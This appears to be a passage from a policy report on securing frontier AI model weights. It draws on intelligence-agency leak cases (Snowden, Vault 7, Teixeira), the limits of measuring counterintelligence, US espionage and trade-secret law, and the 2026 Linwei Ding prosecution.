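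Herbig's data are consistent with the idea that cleared Americans are hard to recruit. Foreign intelligence services directly recruited only 57 of the 207 spies whose path into espionage is known. Another 30 came in through family or friends, and 120 volunteered. But foreign services might rely on volunteers for other reasons, such as FBI surveillance of their officers, so vetting may not fully explain these figures. The figures also show the limits of vetting, since foreign services don't have to find the people who volunteer.

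Some planted applicants are caught. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, to seek a government job. He applied to the CIA and falsely stated on his forms that he had had no contact with foreign officials. The CIA did not hire him, and he received a four-year prison sentence. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman working for North Korea, tried to get himself and several young Koreans into government jobs with access to classified information. The FBI watched him for seven years, and as far as the public record shows, he passed on only publicly available information.

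Cuba had more success by being patient. Besides Montes, it recruited her friend Marta Velazquez, then a student, who went on to work as a lawyer for several federal agencies. It also recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. Myers joined the State Department, obtained a Top Secret clearance, and with his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years. The 2002 report had found that very few spies already intend to spy when they are hired, but the public did not learn of the Myerses until 2009 or of Velazquez until 2013. Such spies may still be rare, but these had years to prepare for the checks and stayed in place for a long time.

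These cases suggest that vetting can delay a foreign service even when it fails to stop the spy. Myers needed several years to reach a job with classified access. Such a delay matters more to a service that wants one model's weights, which soon become outdated, than to one that wants a steady supply of algorithmic insights. Either service can avoid the delay by finding a current employee who is willing to sell secrets.

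## Digital files taken from intelligence agencies and defence contractors

Computer files are a closer precedent for model weights than bomb designs or centrifuge drawings, because a thief can copy them exactly and use some of them immediately. American intelligence agencies have suffered at least five large losses of such files since 2012. Closed networks, guarded buildings, cleared staff and espionage law protected these agencies, so the cases show how state security works from day to day, though not how often it fails.

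### Edward Snowden's downloads

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret NSA documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the agency in Hawaii. Systems administrators maintain other people's computers, so they can often access far more files than their own work requires.

The fullest official account of Snowden's leak is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Its portrait of Snowden as a habitual liar is contested. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that he and other critics strongly deny the review's conclusions, and the committee's staff did not interview him or his NSA colleagues. The review's description of the copying is more reliable because it rests largely on the NSA's forensic work.

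Snowden began downloading files in bulk in July 2012, using two ordinary programs that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators. He wrote simple scripts to collect numbered web pages in order. Later he used his administrator's rights to search other people's personal drives and, according to the committee, asked several colleagues for their login details. He removed about 1.5 million documents from the NSA's own network and another shared by all the intelligence agencies.

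The NSA recorded what people did on ordinary desktop computers, but Snowden found a gap in a hybrid set-up that the Hawaii office used while replacing its equipment. The agency's alerts for unusual network traffic did not go off, because moving large numbers of files was part of his job. When a fellow administrator noticed that his drive was unusually full and asked why, Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. After he changed jobs in 2013, he drove back to his old desk after hours to copy more.

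Vetting also failed. In 2010 the CIA, a former employer of Snowden's, refused him access because of an entry in a clearance database that the agencies share. The NSA had checked the database before that entry appeared and did not learn of it. The contractor that reinvestigated him in 2011 did not speak to his CIA supervisors and obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

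### The reforms and the audits

The NSA responded to Snowden's leaks with 40 measures, known as "Secure the Net". Under the two-person rule, an administrator can't copy files to a removable disk or enter a data centre unless a second authorised person approves. If 10 of an agency's 10,000 employees are spies and partners are chosen at random, a spy has less than a one in a thousand chance of being paired with another spy. But a loyal partner can still be fooled, as Snowden's colleague was.

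Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the Snowden leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that trusted insiders could pose real threats. It began to monitor all its staff, including those who had passed vetting, for unusual behaviour, and independent auditors checked for rule breaches. The House Intelligence Committee thought that even simple steps would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. Its examples were detecting the misuse of download programs, disabling removable disks for staff who didn't need them, and requiring two people for each transfer to a disk.

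In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40 measures, chosen because they carried the most risk. The NSA had effectively carried out two and partly carried out two more, including two-person access to data centres. It had not effectively carried out the other three: monitoring everything administrators did, reducing the number of people with administrator-level access, and reducing the number allowed to move data on removable disks. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

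Before the reforms, the NSA did not know how many people had administrator-level access. It had counted them in a spreadsheet that it no longer had when it was audited. Officials withdrew this access from some users, made them reapply, and reported a reduction they could not document. The number then rose steadily. A year before the audit, the NSA had told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete.

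The NSA replied that it had acted fast in an emergency and had made extensive progress. That may be fair, since the auditors looked only at the riskiest measures and the rest may have gone better. But in 2018 the agency's own inspector general found that two-person controls on data centres were still not properly in place, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same criticism. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2020) found room for improvement in all eight areas of computer security it evaluated.

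The NSA needed more than six years to apply a rule as simple as the two-person rule, even though it knew what had gone wrong and had legal authority and some of the best security specialists in the country. An AI laboratory might move faster because it has fewer buildings and old systems to change, but a promise to adopt the rule is weak evidence that the rule is working.

### Harold Martin and the Shadow Brokers

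Harold Martin worked for a series of government contractors and took classified material home for about 20 years. When the FBI searched his property in Maryland in August 2016, agents found papers and storage devices in his house, shed and car. Prosecutors put the data at up to 50 terabytes, not all of it classified. Martin had a clearance and worked in guarded buildings, but nobody stopped him from carrying the material out, even in the three years after Edward Snowden's leaks. He later received a nine-year sentence, though prosecutors did not show that he had given anything to anyone.

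That same month, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. Investigators considered Martin as a possible source, but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the group. The public still doesn't know who the Shadow Brokers were or how they obtained the tools, and so can't tell which control failed. The tools might have come from an insider, or from an outside computer that NSA hackers had used in an operation.

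In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, a program that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers across a network without any action by their users. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May someone combined EternalBlue with software that encrypts a victim's files and demands a ransom. The resulting program, WannaCry, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

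In June the NotPetya attack spread using EternalBlue and other methods. It began in Ukraine, reached companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. The two governments attributed it to the Russian military.

Two foreign states had apparently used EternalBlue within about ten weeks of its release, without having to discover the flaw or repeat the NSA's research. Someone who stole model weights could likewise use the model without repeating the developer's work. The theft of weights would be harder to remedy, because no patch can disable a stolen model, whereas EternalBlue stopped working on each computer once its owner installed Microsoft's patch.

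The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some of the tools since at least March 2016, before they were published. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. If so, the NSA lost the tools by using them, and better control of its staff would not have prevented the loss.

### The CIA's own account of Vault 7

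On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools and documents, which it called Vault 7. The CIA appointed a task force to investigate. Part of its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) became public after prosecutors used it as evidence in court and Senator Ron Wyden obtained a copy.

The task force concluded that an employee had stolen the data in spring 2016, nearly three years after Snowden's disclosures. It estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the network where the tools were developed lacked user monitoring and adequate records of server activity.

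Officials had certified and accredited the network, and it met all the agency's requirements at the time. But users shared administrator passwords, could reach old data indefinitely and faced no effective controls on removable disks. Most of the sensitive cyber weapons were not in separate compartments. The CIA monitored its main office network well, but it let operational units run their own systems outside the central computing staff's control. No single officer had the power to make sure that every system was secure.

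The unit had put building weapons ahead of protecting its own systems, and the task force said its culture too often favoured "creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". A similar criticism would apply to an AI laboratory racing its competitors. The agency had no commercial competitors, but demand for its tools had much the same effect, so removing market pressure would not necessarily remove the temptation to neglect security.

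The CIA also missed warnings about the employee. Its medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices did not always share what they knew about the same person. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, over the theft, and he later received a 40-year sentence for it and other crimes. Prosecutors said he had copied backup files using administrator access that his managers thought they had removed.

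After the theft of its hacking tools, the CIA had to shut down some intelligence operations, and foreign adversaries learned about its techniques, according to the Washington Post, quoted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*.

The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder with the finished versions of all the tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy out. Size alone may not be enough to protect model weights, though. If the higher estimate of the total loss is right, the thief took the equivalent of seventeen two-terabyte weight files from a network with no effective controls on disks.

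### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance. His maintenance work gave him access to a network shared by the intelligence agencies, the same one Snowden had copied files from a decade earlier. He began posting classified information to an online chat group in February 2022, first as text he typed out and later as photographs of documents he had taken home. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later received a 15-year prison sentence.

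His colleagues noticed something wrong long before that. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence that he didn't need for his work.
- In September a colleague saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had done so.
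- In October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to draw on secret information, and his superiors ordered him to stop his research.
- In January 2023 another colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

Security officials heard only a much weaker version of these concerns. Three people who understood their duty to report him deliberately withheld details, and some feared that the officials would "overreact". The Air Force had an office to combine signs of insider threats from monitoring, personnel files and police records, but it depended on reports from the units.

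The secure building did not prevent the leak either. On some nights only a crew of three was there, and they mainly answered the telephone and checked the air conditioning. Teixeira could work alone for hours, and the unit had no controls on printing. His background check had turned up some negative information. Officials judged that he could still hold a clearance but did not tell his unit what the check had found. The unit might have acted sooner had it known.

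MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people and removed the wing's commander, and that the Air Force gave the group's intelligence work to other units. In the ten years since Snowden's leaks, the agencies had created new offices, rules and duties to report, but a few people in one unit could still make them useless by keeping quiet.

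### How the losses came to light

| Loss | Copying began | Officials noticed | What alerted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | July 2012 | June 2013 | His absence from work and the first newspaper story |
| Martin | 1990s | August 2016 | Reportedly, a tip about messages he had sent online |
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | By August 2016 | Publication, as far as the public knows |
| Vault 7 | Spring 2016 | March 2017 | WikiLeaks' announcement |
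| Teixeira | February 2022 | April 2023 | Documents spreading on social media |

As far as the public record shows, computer monitoring exposed none of the five. In most cases the agency learned of its loss because somebody published the files, which a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to do. The CIA task force admitted that if a state had taken the Vault 7 data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's operational systems.

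Monitoring may have caught other thieves whose cases never became public. But if the theft of a frontier model's weights went unnoticed for a year, the thief could have used the model for most of its useful life.

### Weapons data on contractors' networks

Governments also have to give files to the companies that build their weapons. In 2016 an intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 fighter and other military equipment from a small Australian engineering firm. The firm had around 50 employees, only one of whom worked in IT, and some of its systems still had default passwords. The intruder had access for months before Australian officials found out. American officials told the press that in early 2018 Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a new submarine-launched anti-ship missile.

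In both cases the stolen files were sensitive but unclassified, and the contractor kept them on an ordinary network. Few of the hundreds of suppliers in a weapons programme could do their work if every drawing had to stay in a secure room, although an advocate of classification could argue that these files should have been secret. A spy can collect enough unclassified files to learn something the government would have classified.

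Model weights are in one respect easier to protect than aircraft parts, because a laboratory doesn't have to divide a weight file among suppliers and can keep the number of copies small. It may still have to trust the company that runs its data centre, or an agency that wants a copy for testing, and a government holder is not always more secure. A Pentagon audit of five missile-defence sites in 2018 found weaknesses at all of them, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). Three had not fully introduced two-factor logins, and none consistently recorded why people needed access. Intruders can also get into government networks through commercial software. Russian intelligence reached several federal agencies in 2020 by corrupting an update from the software company SolarWinds.

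### Failures of secrecy and failures of security

Most of the technical failures could happen in any organisation, since companies also share passwords, leave disks uncontrolled, postpone repairs and give administrators too much power. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Gladstone described open flaws at least as serious in a company. Classification did not cause these problems, but neither clearances nor the threat of prison made up for them.

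Some failures did come from the way governments handle secrets. In Teixeira's unit, many people believed that a Top Secret clearance entitled them to read anything they could find on the network. The unit even encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. A need-to-know rule existed, but the clearance had replaced it in practice. A laboratory could make the same mistake by treating everyone who passed vetting as safe.

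The large number of people with clearances made the damage worse. The agencies connected their networks so that analysts could share information, which also let Teixeira, a technician on Cape Cod, read about troop positions in a foreign war. The agencies were worse at sharing warnings about their own staff. The NSA missed the CIA's entry on Snowden, and Teixeira's unit never saw his background check. A single company with one personnel office and one security team should find it easier to limit access and share warnings, although a large company can develop the same divisions.

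Secrecy can also protect bad practice from criticism. According to CPO Magazine, Wyden blamed the CIA's failures on intelligence agencies' exemption from the cybersecurity directives that bind the rest of the federal government. Nextgov reports that until 2018 the NSA's inspector general issued his regular reports to Congress only in classified form.

Intelligence and defence agencies have inspectors with a legal right to examine their systems, and most of what outsiders know about unlocked server racks at the NSA or unrecorded printing at an Air National Guard base comes from them. AI laboratories have no equivalent, so they may look better than the agencies partly because fewer of their failures become public.

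Snowden and Teixeira both had wide access because they maintained computers, and Schulte had used administrator rights. None of them needed to read most of what he took. The Air Force Inspector General observed that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it, but not to the intelligence it holds. A laboratory can apply this principle by encrypting model weights so that the people who repair the servers can't read them.

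## Why the effectiveness of counterintelligence is hard to measure

Anyone choosing whether a company or the state should guard model weights would like to know how often American counterintelligence stops a theft. The public record, including published leaks, doesn't contain that figure, and officials may not have it either.

### Five arrests

The number of spies arrested is not enough to measure how effective counterintelligence is, because the expected number of arrests is the number of spies multiplied by the chance of catching each one, and both are unknown. Suppose one country has 10 spies in its agencies and a 50 per cent chance of catching each, while another has 50 spies and a 10 per cent chance of catching each. Both can expect five arrests, but that would leave five spies at work in the first country and 45 in the second. If arrests rise from five to ten, investigators may have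 become twice as good, or foreign services may have sent twice as many spies.

Officials nevertheless like to quote arrest figures. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that under him the bureau had arrested more Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean spies "than any FBI in history", but NPR could not verify this (*As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind*, 2026). Five people familiar with the matter told NPR that counterintelligence squads in many field offices had filled only 50 to 60 per cent of their positions, because managers had moved staff to violent crime and immigration. The FBI calls this false and says its counterintelligence task forces have grown to more than 1,500 people.

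Patel and his critics could both be right. Counterintelligence cases often take years, so agents who have since left may have done much of the work behind recent arrests. If the squads have shrunk, the number of arrests might not fall until long after spying became easier.

Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that she would rather know how many people the government had expelled and how many spy networks it had fully exposed. Those figures would better measure the damage to a foreign service, but they still cover only what investigators found. Officers may also leave a known spy in place to learn whom he meets, as the CIA reportedly wanted the Dutch to do with Abdul Qadeer Khan. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from a failure to detect him.

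Deterrence is even harder to see, since a country that deterred every spy would make no arrests. A foreign officer may drop a plan to approach a researcher because he thinks the FBI is following him, and any record of that decision would be in his own service's files.

Agencies hide many of their successes to protect their sources, while leakers such as Edward Snowden publicise failures, so counterintelligence can look worse than it is. But it can also look better than it is, because agencies announce arrests and can keep a failure quiet for decades, as the FBI did with the atomic spy Oscar Seborer. Thefts that nobody noticed are missing from both secret and public files. It is unclear which of these distortions is larger.

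There is also no comparison group. Doctors can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but no government will leave half its weapons laboratories unguarded as an experiment. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because they have different secrets and different enemies. Even a proper experiment might mislead, because officials would have to count the thefts at guarded and unguarded sites, and they would probably miss more of them at the unguarded ones.

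### Soviet cables and Cuban double agents

Occasionally a broken code or a defector lets investigators check their past work against the other side's records. In February 1943 the US Army's codebreakers began the work on Soviet telegrams later called Venona. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) count 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States whose covert ties to Soviet intelligence appear in the telegrams. The codebreakers read only a fraction of the telegrams, so Haynes and Klehr think the unread ones probably mentioned many more agents.

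The telegrams mostly used cover names, so investigators could know that a spy existed without knowing who it was. The NSA kept Venona going until 1980, although the set of messages was fixed. Benson (2019) explains in *The Venona Story* that the FBI, the CIA and allied services were still following leads and hoped to identify more of the cover names.

Soviet archives later filled some of the gaps. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied extracts from Soviet intelligence files into notebooks. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014) combines the names in the notebooks with those in the telegrams. It lists the cover name ACORN as William Gold, for example, but many of the people behind the cover names are still unknown. Neither investigators, who had decades to work, nor historians, who had extracts from the KGB's own files, identified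 these spies.

The authorities learned of some of the 349 from defectors and confessions, and a covert relationship could mean something less than stealing secrets, so the figure is not a count of spies whom the FBI missed. American counterintelligence was also watching Germany and Japan more closely during the war than the Soviet Union, which was an ally. Venona is therefore better evidence that many agents can stay hidden than that today's FBI would miss as many.

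In principle, two such lists can be used to estimate roughly how many agents are on neither. Suppose defectors name 100 agents, decoded messages reveal 200, and 40 agents are on both lists. The messages have revealed 40 per cent of the agents the defectors named. If they revealed the same share of all agents, the total is 500, and 240 are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. In practice, a busy spy, known to many colleagues and mentioned in many telegrams, would tend to be on both, so the true total would probably be higher.

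Venona also shows that a counterintelligence success can stay secret for decades. It exposed Klaus Fuchs in 1949, but the NSA did not begin releasing the decoded messages until 1995. Anyone who judged American counterintelligence from public sources in the 1980s would have missed one of its best results.

Florentino Aspillaga, a major in Cuban intelligence who defected to the United States in Vienna in June 1987, revealed a different kind of error. He reportedly told the CIA that nearly every agent it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 was really working for Fidel Castro.

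Cuba then publicised the deception in a series of six television programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes the first, which showed people identified as American diplomats in woods outside Havana. They collected bags, made marks on benches and left electronic equipment, apparently unaware of the camera. According to Time, Cuban double agents also came forward in the series to expose alleged American spies. Cuba had good reason to exaggerate, but Aspillaga's account and the footage support each other.

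For about 25 years, then, the CIA could count its Cuban recruits as successes even though most of them apparently worked for Cuba. Spyscape's *How Cuban Spies Became World Class Intelligence Traffickers* quotes Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst, who wrote that Americans had regarded the Cubans as "bush-league amateurs" until that summer. Advocates of state secrecy count the power to recruit sources inside a foreign service among the state's chief advantages, but an agency that can't tell whether its sources are genuine may pass false warnings to the laboratories it is trying to help.

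Aspillaga's information had limits too. Time reported that he would give American officials the names of 350 Cuban agents inside foreign governments, and that analysts expected the list to cripple Cuban spying for several years. But Ana Montes and Kendall Myers, who were already working for Cuba inside the US government, kept spying into the 2000s.

### What official reviews have measured

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) leads American counterintelligence by law, although the FBI and other agencies do most of the work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Organizational Assessment* (2022) found that the centre's national strategy had no budget, division of responsibilities, implementation plan or performance measures. Mike Orlando, the acting director, said the centre didn't have the authority to set such measures for other agencies.

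The centre reviews the intelligence agencies by sending each one a yearly survey of 59 questions, visiting it and checking whether it has acted on earlier recommendations. William Evanina, Orlando's predecessor, called the result a "qualitative assessment of performance". He also told the Senate committee that nobody was in charge of making agencies follow the strategy, and that the centre "trusts" them to do so. Such a survey can show whether an agency has a counterintelligence programme and how it spends its money, but not how many spies the programme missed.

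There was less evidence about companies. A 2002 law required the centre to survey how vulnerable the government and the private sector were to foreign intelligence, but the centre had carried out no such surveys for about ten years. Officials said they could not feasibly evaluate private companies as well, because they were already struggling to evaluate the agencies. On this evidence, the government had no systematic measurements to support a claim that it would guard a company's secrets better than the company does.

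The Senate committee concluded that American counterintelligence was not ready for the threats it faced, and pointed to the billions of dollars' worth of research and technology that foreign adversaries acquire each year. Michelle Van Cleave, the first head of the office that became the NCSC, told senators that "judging by the record" the office had failed in its principal goals (Van Cleave, 2022, *Statement for the Record*). But the record consists largely of known losses. Without an estimate of what foreign services would have taken unopposed, large losses could mean poor counterintelligence or very determined thieves.

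Congress has since taken a small step towards measurement. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have created a stronger national centre and required a plan for measuring the "execution, performance, and effectiveness" of its strategy. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which passed in December, left out that reform. It instead requires the FBI to tell congressional committees each year how many counterintelligence cases it has opened and how many are active, with separate figures for Russia and China. These figures measure the bureau's activity and are ambiguous in the same way as arrests. A House bill of July 2026 would invest in evaluating counterintelligence programmes, according to ExecutiveGov, but evaluators would still lack data on undetected spies.

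### Tests, delays, access and audits

Some aspects of security can be measured without knowing how many spies there are, most directly by staging a theft. A red team tries to copy a dummy weight file, or bribes an employee who is secretly part of the test, and the organisers record how far it gets. Because they know about every attempt, they can calculate the success rate. If the same team attacked a private laboratory and a classified site, the results would be direct evidence of which guards weights better, though the government would probably keep the classified site's results secret.

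Staged thefts are too few to show much about rare events. If defenders stop all 20 of 20 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Nevo's proposal for RAND's top security level includes one test every three months. At that pace, 20 tests would take five years, and the defences would have changed by then. The tests also miss whatever the testers can't or won't imitate, such as a foreign intelligence service that spends years winning an employee's loyalty.

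Time to detection is also easier to measure in a test, because the organisers know when the theft began. With real spies, the average leaves out the slowest cases because nobody has detected them yet, and Herbig's figures on recent spying careers have the same gap. A falling average could even be a bad sign if investigators still caught careless spies quickly but no longer caught careful ones.

The simplest measure is the number of people with access to the weights, provided the organisation keeps track of it, which the NSA failed to do for its administrators. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of becoming a spy, the chance of at least one doing so within a year would be about 86 per cent with 2,000 people and about 4 per cent with 40. The 0.1 per cent is invented, and a foreign service might concentrate its efforts on those 40. The count also omits people with unrecorded access,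 including intruders using an employee's login.

Audits show whether an organisation follows its own rules. In 2011 President Obama ordered every federal agency with access to classified information to set up an insider-threat programme, and the government later set 26 minimum standards for them. The Senate committee reported considerable improvement afterwards. But meeting a standard doesn't guarantee that a programme catches anyone, as the Vault 7 theft from an accredited CIA network showed. Bad audit findings are more informative than good ones because they identify actual weaknesses, such as an unlocked server rack, even if no spy has found them yet.

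### Laboratories with no known thefts

The same doubt applies to private laboratories, because a year without a reported theft can be weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose an observer thinks there was a 30 per cent chance that a foreign service copied a laboratory's weights last year, and that such a theft would become public one time in five. In 100 such years, 30 would include a theft, and 24 of those thefts would stay hidden. With the 70 years that had no theft, that makes 94 years without a report. After a year without a report, the observer should put the chance of a theft at 24 in 94, or about 26 per cent, which is only slightly below the original 30.

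If nine in ten thefts became public, the same silence would lower the chance to about 4 per cent. A laboratory can make its clean record more meaningful by improving its monitoring and letting outsiders test whether the alarms work. But the observer would still have to trust the laboratory to announce any theft it found, and its executives might have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet.

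## Criminal penalties for stealing AI secrets

The laws that apply to a thief depend partly on whether he stole a government secret or a company's. Stealing a company's trade secrets is already a federal crime, so the threat of prison, which Aschenbrenner counts among the state's advantages, exists without classification. Classification adds deterrence only if it makes punishment heavier, more likely or easier to obtain in court.

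### What prosecutors must prove

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | The defendant wilfully kept national defense information without permission, or gave it to someone not entitled to it | 10 years |
| Espionage Act, section 794 | He gave it to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe that this would harm the United States or help another country | Life, or death in a few cases |
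| Espionage Act, section 798 | He knowingly disclosed classified information about codes or communications intelligence | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act | He passed on secret nuclear data, intending to harm the United States or help another country | Life (10 years if he only had reason to believe it would) |
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 | He stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years |
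| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 | He stole a trade secret for the benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would harm the owner | 10 years |

Section 793 also covers people who gather defence secrets for a foreign country or lose them through gross negligence. Section 798 would protect a model's weights only if the government had classified them and used the model for work such as codebreaking.

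Under the Economic Espionage Act, a trade secret must have value because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a closed frontier model should easily meet both conditions. A spy who copied them for a foreign intelligence service could face 15 years in prison even if the government had never classified them. Prosecutors could add charges such as hacking or acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government.

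### Whether a company's weights are defence information

Congress did not define national defense information, so its meaning comes from court decisions. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the term broadly, to include preparations for war as well as the armed forces. Prosecutors don't have to prove the information was classified, although they usually use its classification as evidence that it was sensitive.

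In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry compiled from magazines, newspapers and conversations with people in the business. The court reasoned that anyone could lawfully have collected the same facts and that the armed services had not tried to keep them secret. Later courts have generally limited espionage convictions to information that the government holds closely and whose disclosure could damage the United States or help an enemy.

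Unclassified weights could pass the second half of that test but would probably fail the first, because a company, rather than the government, holds them closely. Prosecutors would have a better case if the company had built the model for the military. Even then, they would have to show that an engineer knew he was breaking the law, which is much easier to prove when the material has a secrecy marking. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a case of this kind.

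### Classifying what a company owns

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or has the authority to decide who may see it. Weights that a company trained with its own money on its own computers meet none of these conditions. The order also forbids classifying information in order to restrain competition.

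The government could meet the ownership condition by buying the weights, paying for the training or signing a contract that gives it authority over access. If an agency trains its own copy of a model on secret files, it can classify that copy, but the company's original stays unclassified. A president could also rewrite the order without Congress. The new order would not by itself bind a company that had never agreed to keep government secrets, and the company might demand compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, in which case the government must pay for taking them.

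Congress has gone further for nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act protects "Restricted Data", which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of material for them and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it, unless officials declassify it. In 2001 the Energy Department applied this rule to SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed privately. A model able to explain how to build a nuclear weapon might also contain Restricted Data, though courts have not decided whether its weights would count.

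The best-known court test of the rule came in 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no clearance and said he had relied on unclassified documents and interviews. A federal judge temporarily banned publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war. That September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, so it remains unclear whether "born secret" rules are constitutional.

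The judge also relied on a specific law about nuclear secrets, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. If Congress passed one, a ban on copying a terabyte file of model weights might raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban on publishing an article. A law that made algorithmic insights secret from the moment someone thought of them would raise problems closer to those in the *Progressive* case, because it could forbid researchers to discuss their own ideas.

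The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private ideas, but mainly once their inventors apply for patents. If a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the idea secret for a year at a time. Disobeying the order is punishable by up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. An order might cover a new training method, but laboratories have no reason to disclose weights in a patent application.

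Export law may be more useful, because it can restrict who receives privately owned technology without anyone classifying it. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, a higher maximum than for economic espionage. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule covering the weights of some advanced models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

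Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. He took details of Google's AI chips and of the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did not take any model weights.

According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the engineer copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop from spring 2022 to spring 2023, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages. They identified 105 of these as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

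While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, called Zhisuan. He told investors that the company could reproduce Google's computing technology. While he was in China, a former intern swiped his badge at Google's offices to make it look like he was at work. In late 2023 Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in China and locked him out of its network.

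At his trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not protected them properly. Bloomberg Government reported that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury rejected the argument after three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Another jury might take the argument more seriously, so a laboratory that gives too many people access to its secrets could lose the protection of criminal law.

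The economic espionage counts failed over the timing of Ding's intentions. Prosecutors had to show that he meant the theft to benefit China's government, or knew that it would. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that they did not need to show that the government had sponsored it, Courthouse News reported. Their main evidence of Ding's intent came from the last months of 2023, when he applied to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai and planned work with state-controlled bodies. But the thefts they had presented to the jury ended in April of that year.

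On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding on those seven counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", but this did not show what Ding had intended when he copied the files. Prosecutors replied that Ding's download of the same files in December 2023 was part of the same crime, but they had not argued this to the jury. They may therefore have lost these counts partly because of how they presented the case.

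Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. The defence wanted three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, which would put the recommended range at zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

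The judge called the theft "systematic, brazen" and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay about $190,000. Press reports differ on the fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The 14 original counts carried a maximum sentence of 175 years.

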